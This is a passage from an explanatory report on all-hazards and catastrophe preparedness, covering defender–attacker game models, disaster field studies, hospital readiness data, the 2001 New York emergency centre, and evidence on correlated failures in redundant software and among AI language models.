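| 500 | 6.1 | Effort rises to 12.5, then falls | 49 |

A highly motivated attacker thus reacts to moderate defences by trying harder. At a defence level of 11.5, the attacker in the last row has doubled their effort. The chance of a successful attack has still fallen from 8.6% to 5.0%, but a planner who assumed constant effort would have predicted 3.3%. In this example, more defence never makes a successful attack more likely. Zhuang and Bier compare the attacker's extra effort to what Cold War theorists called escalation.

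Complete deterrence is possible in this model only when the defender moves first. If both sides choose at the same time, a defender who expected no attack would spend nothing on preventing one, which would make an attack worthwhile. A defender who moves first can visibly build enough protection to deter the attacker. This is worthwhile against the attacker who values the damage at 25, if the defender has enough to lose, but deterring the attacker who values it at 500 can cost more than it is worth.

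Zhuang and Bier conclude that a defender should generally advertise defences instead of hiding them. Their proof requires the attacker to have a single best response, which is not always the case. In the ten-route illustration, if the government picks the open route at random and keeps it secret, all ten routes look the same to the attacker, and the expected damage from an attack drops from 100 to 19. Publicising strong defences and concealing the gaps can make sense, but gaps are hard to conceal when the preparations include public stockpiles and published plans.

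The balance between the two kinds of protection also changes with the number of targets. In another of Zhuang and Bier's examples, a defender with one target spends 1 unit protecting it against terrorism and nothing on natural disasters. If there is also a second target that the attacker values 30 times as much, the attacker loses interest in the original target. The defender then spends 0.4 units protecting the original target against natural disasters and 0.5 units protecting the new one against terrorism.

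When there are many targets, protecting them one by one is less cost-effective, because an attacker can always redirect effort to a less defended one. Zhuang and Bier infer that this favours all-hazards approaches and protection against natural disasters. The inference about all-hazards approaches goes beyond their model, in which each dollar protects against either attack or disaster but never both. They also suggest that the US Department of Homeland Security may have put too much emphasis on terrorism.

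Zhuang and Bier's result on simultaneous attacks points to a weakness in one generic measure, the shared reserve of equipment. An attacker who is drawn to very large losses may attack two targets together when neither would be worth attacking alone, which Zhuang and Bier offer as a possible explanation for the four hijackings of 11 September 2001. A shared reserve saves money because its owners rarely all need it at once, but an attacker can make them all need it at once by striking them together.

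### The price of all-hazards protection

*Defending against terrorism, natural disaster, and all hazards* (Hausken, Bier and Zhuang, 2009) adds the option of all-hazards protection, which works against both terrorism and natural disaster. The defender can buy this or protection against only one of the two, and the terrorist chooses how fiercely to attack.

Models of this kind use a contest success function, which converts the two sides' efforts into a probability that one of them wins. In the simplest version, an attacker who puts in effort *a* against a defence of *d* succeeds with probability

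*a* / (*a* + *d*).

If the attacker and defender make equal efforts, the attacker has a 50% chance of success. A defence three times as large as the attack cuts that to 25%. If all-hazards protection works fully against terrorism, each unit of it adds as much to the defence, *d*, as a unit of terrorism-only protection. It also reduces the damage from a natural disaster, where there is no attacker to respond.

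Whether the defender buys all-hazards protection depends on its price. Suppose one unit of disaster-only protection costs $3 million, one unit of terrorism-only protection costs $2 million, and one unit of all-hazards protection provides the same protection as one unit of each.

- If all-hazards protection costs less than $2 million a unit, it is cheaper than either specialised kind, and the defender buys nothing else.
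- Somewhere between $2 million and $5 million, the defender still buys it for the protection that both hazards require, but may add some of one specialised kind. Hausken and colleagues find that the more cost-effective of the two joins in.
- Above $5 million, which is the sum of the two separate prices, the defender buys none of it.

The limit is lower if coverage is incomplete. If a unit of the generic measure does only half as much against terrorism as a specialised unit, it replaces $3 million of disaster protection and $1 million of terrorism protection, so it is worth at most $4 million. If it does nothing against terrorism, it replaces only the disaster protection and is worth at most $3 million.

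Hausken and colleagues compare three orders of play: both sides move together, the defender moves first, or the terrorist moves first. If one side's effort takes few enough resources relative to the other's, that side wants to move first, because it can then commit so much that the other side gives up. When the terrorist has this advantage, the defender gives up and leaves the target unprotected. The two sides often prefer opposite orders of play but sometimes agree. Zhuang and Bier had left out the case in which the attacker moves first because they thought it mostly describes tactics during an attack, not long-term investment.

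Some measures protect every target but not against every hazard. *Defending against Terrorist Attacks with Limited Resources* (Powell, 2007) considers border defence, intelligence and counterterrorist operations, which protect all sites if they succeed. They leave an attacker no undefended site to switch to, but they do nothing about an earthquake. Powell also models threats that are partly strategic, such as the danger to public health from bioterrorism and new natural diseases. A laboratory network that identifies unfamiliar microbes helps against both and covers every city.

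Haphuriwat and Bier (2011), in *Trade-offs between target hardening and overarching protection*, compared protecting individual sites with measures that protect many targets collectively, including public health and emergency response. They applied their model to critical assets in Wisconsin. In some cases, the model's allocation was substantially better than the actual one by the model's own measure, though neither has been tested against real attacks.

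### What the models leave unmeasured

The models show which quantities matter, such as how much the attacker values the damage or what a unit of all-hazards protection costs, but rarely give figures for them. Zhuang and Bier say they want qualitative insights and do not expect anyone to base specific decisions on their model, because its parameters are hard to estimate. The same increase in defence can raise or lower an attacker's effort, depending on a value that perhaps only the attacker knows.

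Zhuang and Bier also assume that both sides know the rules of the game, including how much each side values each target. They expect that relaxing this assumption would change little. Bier, Cox and Azaiez are more doubtful about such assumptions in general. They point out that some game models rely on both sides having unrealistic powers of calculation, and that game theory has predicted people's behaviour in experiments only to a limited extent. People can learn good strategies by playing repeatedly, but a group that plans one elaborate attack has no chance to learn this way.

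Even the probability of an attack is hard to define in these circumstances. In one of Brown and Cox's examples, experts rank five possible attacks by likelihood, and an attacker who knows the ranking always chooses the one in the middle. The two attacks ranked most likely then have a probability of zero, however good the experts are. In another example, the attacker chooses whichever attack the experts consider most likely to succeed, so even a random ranking would prove right.

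It is also hard to measure how much protection a generic measure gives against a particular hazard. A dike and a security fence can each be priced for the hazard they address, but it is much less clear how many units of terrorism protection a state gets from a better emergency communications network. Without that number, nobody can tell whether the price is above or below Hausken and colleagues' limit. The ten-route illustration has the same weakness, because it assumes that the generic measure works on every route.

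### When the preparations become targets

An attacker who cannot find a gap in the preparations may try to destroy them. A large grain store can burn, and a national stockpile of medicine is kept in a fixed place that an attacker could target. An attacker can also defeat a warning system without damaging it, by triggering enough false alarms that people stop responding to it.

*Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) uses the US Strategic Petroleum Reserve, a backup supply of crude oil, as an example of infrastructure that needs protection against terrorists. In this kind of model, the attacker looks for the most damaging attack, and the operators then make the best use of whatever is left. The value of a reserve is what it can still deliver after such an attack, which may be much less than it holds.

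Ten small stores are harder for an attacker to destroy than one large one, provided that they do not share a pipeline, a supplier or a computer system. But dispersed stores usually cost more to guard and maintain, and dispersal adds little protection against a drought or a hurricane that would have missed the single store.

The most extreme version of the problem is an actor who deliberately tries to reach everyone, which Cotton-Barratt and colleagues call agency risk. It is one of three ways they consider that a catastrophe could directly kill every human being. The catastrophe might be everywhere at once, like a toxin spread through the whole atmosphere; people might carry it with them, like a virus; or an actor, human or otherwise, who can anticipate the survivors' plans might go looking for them. They dismiss a fourth possibility, that it would reach everyone by chance, as too unlikely.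 Agency risk also includes an actor who wants to reach everyone for some other purpose and kills them by accident.

Suppose there are ten isolated refuges and a catastrophe has a 50% chance of destroying each one. If the refuges fail independently, the chance of losing all ten is about 1 in 1,000. But a list of their locations becomes a common cause of failure if a hostile agent obtains it, because the agent can attack the refuges one after another, and if it has the means to destroy one, it can probably destroy the rest.

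Refuges could still help. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues suggest that resilience to agency risk could be improved by measures that keep working after infrastructure and social order have broken down, such as permanently staffed, self-sufficient underground refuges. The staff would not have to reach safety after an attack began because they would already be inside. The refuges would also have to stay hidden, or be so hard to reach that the agent would not make the effort. That may stop a small group of extremists, but it is much less reliable against an agent with large resources and plenty of time.

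Few attackers want to kill everyone or are able to. A terrorist group that blacks out a region has usually used most of its resources to do so, and the region's generators and food stores then work much as they would after a storm. Agency risk is a strong argument against relying on refuges to prevent extinction, but a weak one against ordinary backup supplies.

### Taking more risk because one feels protected

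The people whom a measure protects may also react to it by taking more risks, because they expect to suffer less from them. Economists call this risk compensation, and it is most likely to cancel out the benefit of weak measures. If a measure removes 20% of the loss from every catastrophe, a 25% increase in the frequency of catastrophes cancels its benefit, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If it removes 60%, catastrophes would have to become two and a half times as frequent.

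The classic evidence comes from road safety. In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that drivers had responded to new car safety rules by driving more dangerously, which offset virtually all of the benefit and moved some of the deaths from drivers to pedestrians. Later work has mostly found smaller effects. In 2003 Alma Cohen and Liran Einav found that American seat belt laws reduced traffic deaths, and they saw no significant sign that drivers had become less careful.

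Flood protection is a closer parallel to catastrophe. Levees stop the frequent small floods, people build on the land behind them, and the rare flood that overtops the levee does more damage than it would have without the levee. The geographer Gilbert White drew attention to this problem in the 1940s. One reply is that levees are often built to make land usable, so the extra buildings are partly a benefit. But that benefit doesn't matter to a planner whose only aim is to reduce the worst losses.

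Both examples suggest that the effect occurs only when people notice the protection and gain something from the additional risk. A driver saves time by speeding and a developer makes money by building on a flood plain, but a household that stores two weeks of food gains nothing from a more dangerous world.

Companies and governments may be more likely than individuals to take greater risks when they expect protection from the consequences. A laboratory that works on dangerous pathogens might spend less on containment if it expected a rapid vaccine programme to limit the harm from a leak. Researchers can measure this effect in road accidents, which are common, but global catastrophes are so rare that arguments about whether it applies to them rest on analogy. A regulator can reduce the danger without knowing its exact size by refusing to relax containment standards when vaccine programmes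 improve.

### Civil defence as a provocation

The most serious objection to preparedness is that measures that reduce deaths in a nuclear war could also make the war more likely, because a rival may mistake them for preparations to attack. Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to inflict unacceptable damage in retaliation. If one country builds shelters and plans to evacuate its cities, its rival may conclude that it expects to survive a retaliatory strike and is therefore more willing to strike first. The rival might then build more weapons or, in a crisis, attack before the evacuation is complete.

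The Soviet civil defence programme provoked some of this reaction in the 1970s. Paul Nitze, a former senior American defence official, argued in 1976 that it could give Moscow an advantage in a nuclear confrontation, and wanted the United States to respond. The CIA judged in 1978 that the programme might save many lives under favourable conditions, but that it would not embolden Soviet leaders to run a higher risk of nuclear attack, because they could not be confident of how well it would work.

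Rivals do sometimes see civil defence as a threat, but it is unclear whether this has ever made war more likely. No nuclear war followed from the Soviet programme, but there have been so few severe crises that this is only weak evidence that such programmes are safe. The negotiators of the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty accepted the general argument about defences and strictly limited the systems that could shoot down incoming missiles, but they set no limits on shelters or evacuation plans.

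How threatening a measure looks depends on who takes it and when. Switzerland has shelter places for its whole population, and this alarms nobody because the country has no nuclear weapons to use in a first strike. For a nuclear power, the most dangerous measure is probably a sudden evacuation during a crisis, because it looks like the last step before an attack. Food reserves that it has built up over many years, and that would be equally useful after a volcanic eruption, are much harder to mistake for preparation for an attack.

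## Field studies: do different disasters make the same demands?

Planners need evidence from real disasters to judge how much a generic measure does against each hazard, because neither the expected-value formula nor the game models can provide it. The largest body of such work comes from the Disaster Research Center, which began at Ohio State University in 1963 and later moved to the University of Delaware. Its staff had carried out over 535 field studies by 1993, according to *Human and Group Behavior in the Emergency Period of Disasters* (Quarantelli, 1993), a summary of the findings by one of the sociologists who first ran the centre. The centre's *DRC Around the World* puts the current total at over 700.

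The main claim all-hazards planners take from these studies is that disasters with quite different causes pose many of the same problems for responders.

### Two kinds of demand

Dynes, Quarantelli and Kreps (1972) gave the claim its standard form in *A Perspective on Disaster Planning*, drawing on more than 100 disasters. They distinguished the demands a hazard makes on a community from those created by the effort to respond.

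- Hazard-made demands include warning, preparations just before impact, search and rescue, care of the injured and dead, food and shelter, restoring essential services, protection against further dangers such as fire, and public order.
- Response-made demands are communication, continuing assessment of the situation, mobilising people and equipment, coordination, and settling who has authority.

The demands a hazard itself creates depend on its physical effects. A collapsed building requires heavy lifting gear, a chemical leak requires decontamination, and a pandemic requires isolation wards but no rescue from rubble.

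Response-made demands arise because many organisations that rarely deal with each other suddenly have to work together. *Twenty Criteria for Evaluating Disaster Planning and Managing* (Quarantelli, 1994) reports that researchers counted 346 organisations on the scene of a massive fire in Canada in 1990. Each needed to find out what the others knew, which equipment was free and who could give orders. They would have needed much the same information in a flood. Only response-made demands are largely the same across hazards, so the field studies support generic training and coordination much more directly than they support spare generators or stored food.

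The boundary between the two kinds of demand is not sharp. Dynes and his co-authors list warning as a demand made by the hazard, but it is the leading example of a generic one in Quarantelli's 1994 paper. Both can be right, because warning includes detecting the hazard and alerting people to it. Detecting a tsunami takes different instruments from detecting a virus, but the same kind of message persuades people to leave whether the threat is a cyclone, a chemical spill or radioactive fallout. A city therefore needs several kinds of detector but only one system for alerting the public.

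Quarantelli also argues that a hazard's type matters less than its speed, forewarning, duration and scope. Most earthquakes and explosions present planners with similar problems because neither gives people time to evacuate, while two chemical accidents can differ completely if one explodes and the other slowly pollutes a river. On this view, a plan for floods and tornadoes can carry over to an unfamiliar hazard that unfolds at a similar speed over a similar area, but not necessarily to all hazards.

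Even a well-practised response can go wrong without knowledge of the hazard. Firefighters normally reach and attack a fire as fast as they can, but with an unidentified chemical they should hold back until they know what it is. According to Quarantelli, some fire departments turned minor chemical accidents into major ones by rushing in as they would at a fire.

Field researchers also found that, contrary to common belief, people seldom panic or wait passively for help, whatever the hazard. After a tornado struck the Flint area of Michigan in 1953, residents rescued between two thirds and three quarters of the 927 casualties and got them to hospital within about four hours, with almost no help from formal organisations. Planners can therefore count on neighbours to help in any kind of disaster, at least with tasks that do not require special skills or equipment.

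### How the centre chose its cases

Quarantelli described the centre's methods in a 1966 talk, later published as *Problems of Field Research* (1998). Staff followed the news for disasters that might be worth studying, then telephoned local radio stations and news agencies to check how bad the damage was. A small team flew out as soon as it could, and five people were in Anchorage within 24 hours of the Alaskan earthquake of 1964. The team watched the emergency operations and talked to officials while memories were fresh. If the case looked worthwhile, researchers returned to interview people in the organisations under the most strain.

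The centre also ran laboratory exercises. After an explosion at the Indianapolis Coliseum in 1963, researchers used the police tapes from that night to write a script for a plane crash. They brought in police dispatchers from Columbus, Ohio, who thought they were in a communications exercise. Ten minutes into the third session, the researchers began to flood them with emergency calls.

These methods work well for finding which problems recur. They work much less well for finding whether preparation reduces the damage, because the centre looked for events that disrupted community life. Quarantelli explained that mining towns often did not qualify, because they expected accidents and everyone knew what to do, so there was little disruption. Leaving out towns that cope this well makes it impossible to estimate how often good preparation prevents a disaster.

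The centre preferred sudden events to slow ones for the same reason. Dynes and his co-authors also excluded very large events. They thought a disaster with 10,000 casualties too unlikely in the United States to plan for, and called nuclear catastrophes "hypothetical improbabilities" for most citizens. They also excluded riots, although the centre had studied some, because people in conflict behave differently from people facing a common danger. Most of the research that Quarantelli reviewed in 1994 came from rich countries.

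The several hundred visits also do not amount to several hundred independent disasters. Half of the 16 deployments that the centre lists for the 1960s were return visits to places it had already studied, and its list for the 1970s includes Mardi Gras and the Kentucky Derby. A common pattern across so many visits is still strong evidence.

Recurring demands would justify generic planning only if the planning helped people meet them. Quarantelli reported "only a partial correlation" between planning for disasters and managing them well. Some plans are bad. Others are reasonable, but officials follow them too rigidly to adapt when the disaster takes an unexpected course.

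### Readiness in 24 Israeli hospitals

*Evidence-based support for the all-hazards approach to emergency preparedness* (Adini, Goldberg and colleagues, 2012) is one of the few field studies that had scores to compare. It used them to test whether hospitals that are ready for one kind of emergency are also ready for others. The study covered 24 general hospitals in Israel and three scenarios: a mass casualty event, a toxicological event such as a chemical release, and a biological event such as a pandemic or an attack with a pathogen.

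Their checklist had 490 items, and 239 of them applied to all three scenarios. Another 67 applied only to mass casualty events, 78 to toxicological events and 106 to biological ones. One item was whether the emergency department had at least 15 protective masks immediately available, and another was whether the nurse in charge could use the public address system. A panel of 229 experts rated the importance of the items. Sixteen inspectors from the health ministry and the military's Home Front Command then read each hospital's written procedures and visited the site.

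The researchers compared how the hospitals ranked in each scenario. A correlation of 1 would mean that the hospitals came in the same order both times, and 0 would mean that the two rankings were unrelated. The correlation was .548 between mass casualty and toxicological events, .541 between mass casualty and biological events, and .458 between toxicological and biological events. Squared, these figures mean that one ranking accounts for between 21% and 30% of the variation in another. A hospital that was ready for a bombing was more likely than average to be ready for a chemical release, but there were many exceptions.

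Adini and colleagues also split readiness into four components and correlated each one with the overall scores. The most informative correlations are between a component for one scenario and overall readiness for a different one, such as training for biological events and readiness for mass casualties. Each component has six of these.

| Component | Significant correlations with readiness for other scenarios | Size |
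|---|---|---|
| Training and drills | 6 of 6 | .44 to .57 |
| Written procedures | 3 of 6 | .44 to .58 |
| Staff knowledge | 3 of 6 | .44 to .62 |
| Infrastructure and equipment | 1 of 6 | .51 |

Training scores carried across all three scenarios, while equipment scores mostly did not. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of demand. Drills give staff practice in communicating and sharing out work, which any emergency requires, whereas a decontamination shower is useful only against contamination.

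Some individual results are odd. For example, hospitals whose written procedures for mass casualty events were better were more prepared for toxicological events but not for mass casualty events. The researchers suggest that experienced staff rely less on documents in an emergency they know well. The result could also be due to chance, since one or two of the 36 correlations would probably reach significance even if nothing were related. The result for training is more convincing than any single correlation because it is consistent.

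The study cannot show that preparing for one emergency causes readiness for another. As Adini and colleagues acknowledge, a hospital with strong leadership may do everything well. Israeli policy could also explain part of the pattern, because the government had already told hospitals to prepare for all three scenarios on similar principles. The study had no comparison group of hospitals that planned for each hazard separately.

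A further problem is that the paper does not make clear whether all 239 common items counted towards each of the three scores. If they did, the scores would be correlated partly because they shared items. This overlap alone would produce correlations above .7 if the items had equal weight and varied independently. The real items met neither condition, so the effect of the overlap is unknown, but it could explain much of the result.

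Above all, the inspectors measured readiness, not outcomes. A high score meant that a hospital had done what experts thought it should do, but the study has no data on whether more of its patients would survive a real emergency. The study's conclusion that procedures, training and drills "improve preparedness for different types of emergencies" is stronger than correlations can support.

### New York's emergency centre in 2001

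New York City was supposed to coordinate its response to emergencies from an operations centre in 7 World Trade Center, next to the twin towers. Staff evacuated the centre after the attack on 11 September 2001, and the building collapsed that afternoon. James Kendra and Tricia Wachtendorf, then at the Disaster Research Center, studied how the city replaced the centre.

Staff first worked from temporary quarters. Within about three days they moved to Pier 92, a ship terminal on the Hudson River several kilometres to the north, where they set up a larger centre than the one they had lost. The pier was available because the city had been preparing it for a bioterrorism drill on 12 September, in which officials would have practised handing out medicine.

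The city had mostly planned the organisation. Kendra and Wachtendorf emphasise that the organisation survived the loss of its building because people from different agencies already knew one another and what each was supposed to do. Some of this came from preparing for a quite different hazard. Rotanz, who had directed the city's bioterrorism planning, also played a leading part in setting up and running the centre at the pier, according to the introduction to a talk he gave (Rotanz 2002).

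The 9/11 Commission, the official inquiry into the attacks, later found that the city had no backup site. Staff had to improvise the new premises, bringing in furniture, computers and telephone lines and laying out the space as they went. They could do this because the rest of the city was intact and the state and federal governments could send help. Kendra and Wachtendorf describe these plentiful resources as a substitute for redundancy that the city had never paid for.

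Officials were lucky in the date of the drill. Otherwise, they would probably have found another large building, but they would have lost time. They were also lucky that the attackers did not go on to look for the replacement centre. Because the response took place after the attackers had stopped, the case offers no evidence about responding to an opponent who keeps adapting.

Opinions differ on how well the response went. *Strength of a City*, an essay for the Social Science Research Council, says emergency management continued without interruption through an event beyond the city's worst-case plans. Small Wars Journal's *Responding to Urban Disasters, Post Two* describes a rivalry between the police and fire departments that had already affected their cooperation, and tensions during the response with no overall manager to settle them. These are failures of coordination and authority, two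 of the five response-made demands, so keeping the organisation running was not enough to meet them all.

The case is good evidence for the value of staff who have trained together, but also a warning about where to put them. According to Small Wars Journal, advisers had resisted the mayor's plan to move the centre from a secure site across the Brooklyn Bridge. The city chose a building beside a complex that terrorists had bombed in 1993, which exposed its coordinators to the same event they might have to respond to. This is a common-cause failure, and a second site in Brooklyn would have been cheap protection against it.

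### Why catastrophes may be different

New York could rebuild its centre quickly because the damage was confined to a small part of the city. Quarantelli had long argued that this is typical of disasters but not of larger events, and made the distinction explicit in Quarantelli (2000), *Emergencies, Disasters and Catastrophes Are Different Phenomena*. Hurricane Katrina, which flooded 80% of New Orleans in 2005, gave the argument much more force. In another essay for the Social Science Research Council, *Catastrophes Are Different from Disasters*, Quarantelli describes six ways in which a catastrophe differs in kind:

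- It damages most or all of the buildings in a community, including the bases of the emergency services.
- Local officials cannot do their jobs, because they are dead, injured or cut off.
- Nearby communities cannot help, because they need help themselves.
- Most everyday activities stop at once, from schools to telephones.
- National media coverage is longer, less carefully checked and more likely to spread rumours.
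- Top national politicians become directly involved, and a symbolic visit is no longer enough.

Catastrophes differ from major disasters in three ways that matter most for generic preparation. They can destroy most of the housing, leave towns without the local staff they need to respond, and prevent nearby communities from helping. The 1985 Mexico City earthquake, which Quarantelli counts as a major disaster, destroyed less than 2% of the city's housing, and homeless residents could move in with friends or relatives. Hurricane Hugo destroyed or badly damaged more than 90% of the homes on St Croix in 1989, leaving hardly anyone to move in with. After the 2004 tsunami, some towns in Indonesia had lost nearly all their medical staff. After Katrina, the small towns of southern Mississippi got no help from New Orleans, where they would normally have turned after a hurricane.

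In a catastrophe, local responders, their equipment and outside help fail together, although they are supposed to back one another up. The response-made demands remain, and may well be greater, but the event has removed the means of meeting them. Quarantelli therefore expects slower assessment, worse information and more trouble with coordination than in a disaster.

The differences between disasters and catastrophes are a serious objection to extending all-hazards planning to the largest events, and Quarantelli raised it after decades of arguing for generic planning. He thought the earlier findings still had some use. Individuals behave in much the same way in catastrophes as in disasters. They rarely panic, families mostly evacuate together and neighbours help one another. Plans should still stay close to people's everyday routines and be built from the ground up. But the differences are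 greater for organisations than for individuals, and greater still for whole societies, which makes the findings harder to apply to the world as a whole.

### From a local disaster to a global one

A global catastrophe would not necessarily have all six features. A pandemic can leave every building standing and every telephone working but leave too few staff and make countries compete for the same supplies, as COVID-19 did. A power grid failure across several continents would leave people healthy but unable to communicate. Both disasters share the third feature, the loss of the outside help that emergency management relies on.

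Response-made demands probably arise in any catastrophe, since people always need to communicate and decide who is in charge. Dynes and his co-authors come close to saying so when they write that all emergencies share some elements "almost by definition". But this gives planners little guidance, because the same five demands arise in organising a large festival. Planners need to know whether a particular drill or chain of command would still work when the hazard is unfamiliar and much larger, and the evidence on that comes almost entirely from local events.

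The findings are also harder to apply to long disasters, because the centre's researchers concentrated on the emergency period, which in most of their cases lasted hours or days. Findings about the first days of a flood are a reasonable guide to the first days of a global food shortage, but a poor one to its second winter. Neighbours who share food for a week may not do so through a year of failed harvests, and officials make worse decisions when they are exhausted.

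The field studies are also a weak guide to very fast hazards. Quarantelli advises planners to prioritize an appropriate response over a quick one, and to find out what is happening before acting. This is sensible after a tornado, when most of the damage is already done. But some hazards, such as computer viruses, can keep spreading while officials gather information, and it may be too late to contain them by the time officials act.

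## Experiments and operating records on redundancy

Field studies provide stronger evidence for shared training and coordination than for spare equipment, so the case for spare equipment needs other evidence. Redundancy works only if the units do not fail together, even though it appears to be the most cause-independent measure. Programmers, nuclear engineers and AI researchers have all collected evidence on how often redundant units fail together.

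### The common-cause formula

Suppose each of *n* backup units has a probability *q* of failing when needed. If the failures are independent, the chance that all of them fail is *q*ⁿ. Three units that each fail 1% of the time would then all fail together one time in a million.

Now suppose that a fraction *β* of each unit's failures comes from causes that disable every unit at once, such as a flood or contaminated fuel. The chance that all *n* fail together is then about

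*βq* + ((1 − *β*)*q*)ⁿ.

The part before the plus sign is the chance of a shared failure, which stays the same however many units there are. The part after it is the chance that every unit fails for a reason of its own. Reliability engineers call this the beta-factor model. For units that fail 1% of the time, it gives these chances of losing them all:

| Number of units | No shared causes | 1% of failures have a shared cause | 5% of failures have a shared cause |
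|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 5,000 | 1 in 1,700 |
| 3 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 9,900 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 4 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,000 |

If one failure in twenty has a shared cause, three generators all fail about once in 2,000 times, instead of the once in a million expected if every failure were independent. Adding a fourth generator of the same kind lowers the chance of losing them all by less than 0.2%. Moving one of the three to an upper floor and giving it its own fuel helps far more. If none of the shared causes can then affect it, the chance of losing all three drops to about 1 in 170,000.

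Engineers usually estimate *β* from records of past failures, and common estimates lie between 1% and 10%. Each estimate is an average over the causes in the record. *β* is close to zero for worn bearings and close to one for a flood in a basement that holds every generator. A planner who chooses redundancy because the next cause is unknown therefore doesn't know *β* for that cause either.

The planner can still list what the units have in common, such as a building, a fuel tank, a supplier or a piece of software, and remove as many of these shared dependencies as possible. This requires much less foresight than predicting the hazard. A planner could have seen that millions of Windows computers ran the same CrowdStrike security software without predicting the faulty update that stopped them in July 2024.

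### Twenty-seven programs for one task

Redundancy has worked well for hardware because parts wear out at different times. Copying a program doesn't protect against design mistakes, as NASA's *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* points out, because every copy contains the same ones. In the 1970s computer scientists proposed a remedy called N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately, all the versions run side by side, and the majority answer is used.

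Knight and Leveson's 1986 experiment, reported in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, is the classic test of whether programs written separately from the same specification fail independently. They had 27 students, nine at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each write a program to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases and compared the results with those of a trusted reference program.

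Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed in fewer than 1% of cases. If the programs had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in about 126 cases. They did so in 1,255, including two cases in which eight programs failed at once. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis of independence with more than 99% confidence.

Students at universities 3,000 miles apart made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but not at the program's limited precision. More than one student overlooked one of the two ways in which three points can lie on a straight line. When Knight and Leveson asked which parts of the task had been hardest, the answers were surprisingly similar. The students may have made the same mistakes simply because some parts of the problem were difficult for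 everyone.

Voting still helped a lot. Groups of three programs failed in about 4 cases per 100,000 on average, compared with 70 for a single program. But if the programs had failed independently, groups of three would have failed in about 0.1 cases per 100,000, given the programs' individual failure rates.

Algirdas Avizienis, one of the inventors of N-version programming, and several former students criticized the experiment as a classroom exercise with a casual programming process. They argued that a more rigorous process would have eliminated most of the faults. In their own six-version experiment at UCLA, they had found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance.

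*A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* argues that the critics counted the wrong thing. A majority vote fails when most of the programs fail on the same input, even if the faults are in different parts of their code. The UCLA specification was also 64 pages long and prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers little room to differ. The paper's best evidence is a later NASA experiment with 20 programs, which used a development method close to UCLA's and had one of the critics on its team. Its results also contradicted the assumption that the programs fail independently.

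Knight and Leveson had the stronger case in this exchange, although they claimed only that independence had failed for one small program. They objected to relying on voting for extreme reliability, not to voting itself. American regulators, for example, expect critical aircraft systems to fail no more than once per billion hours. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, showed why experiments cannot establish whether a system's versions fail independently at that level. A billion hours is about 114,000 years, so nobody can run the system long enough to find out. The same difficulty applies to any backup against a very rare catastrophe.

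### Correlated errors between AI models

AI coding agents, which write and test programs with little supervision, have made extra versions easy to produce. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) used them to repeat the 1986 experiment with the original specification. Five agent systems, 23 models and three programming languages were combined to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more programs failed together in 429 of a million cases, compared with the 115 expected if they failed independently.

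Most of these shared failures came from one geometry mistake. The task required the smallest circle that contains three points, but many programs computed the circle that passes through all three, which can be larger. Voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131 per million. A single very bad program accounted for more than half of the original average, and its partners could usually outvote it. Many groups shared the geometry mistake, which voting could not correct, and the worst groups still failed 419 times per million.

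*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) reports similar results across 224 programming problems and 12 models. Majority votes among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, only 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all five came from one model, the gain was only 24% of that expected. Failures also overlapped more on extreme inputs, such as the largest that a problem allowed. If that pattern is general, a *β* measured under ordinary conditions will be too low for the unusual conditions in which a backup matters most.

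Language models also share mistakes outside programming. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Random guesses among the wrong options would have matched a third of the time. Models from the same company shared more errors, but so did accurate models from different companies.

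In a simulated job market, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interview. About 20% of applicants got no interview, compared with about 0.3% if the 20 decisions had been independent.

There is a simple way to convert such correlations into a number of useful opinions. If every pair of errors has correlation *r*, averaging *n* estimates is worth about

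*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent ones. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the errors of different models on rough numerical estimates had a correlation of 0.591, so 30 estimates were worth only 1.65 independent ones. Even an unlimited number would be worth less than 1.7. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a mean correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three leading companies, which makes the three worth about 1.2 forecasters. Human forecasters usually have correlations of 0.1 to 0.3, so three of them are worth about two. *Hidden Clones* (2026) reaches a similar result by another method: 17 models that answer questions about images had the statistical weight of fewer than three independent voters.

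These correlations may still understate the risk that every model fails at once. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) tested 67 models from 21 providers on 330 mathematics problems. All 67 models were wrong on 5.2% of the problems, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from the correlations between pairs of models. These failures correspond to the shared part of the common-cause formula, because no method of choosing among the models' answers can give a correct one when all of them are wrong. The 5.2% figure rests on only 17 problems, though, and a mistake in the answer key would look like a shared failure.

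Voting can also reject a correct answer. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of questions, but the majority was right on only 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%. When models were wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time.

Using a mixture of models can still help. Nogueira and colleagues found that combining different models worked better than repeating one, and in *The ORCA Benchmark* (2025), five models' failures on everyday calculations were only partly correlated (about 0.38 to 0.65). It's less clear whether shared errors will become more of a problem as models improve. Kim and colleagues found more shared errors among accurate models, but in the programming study the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models. The two studies measured different things, and companies have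 since replaced most of the models involved.

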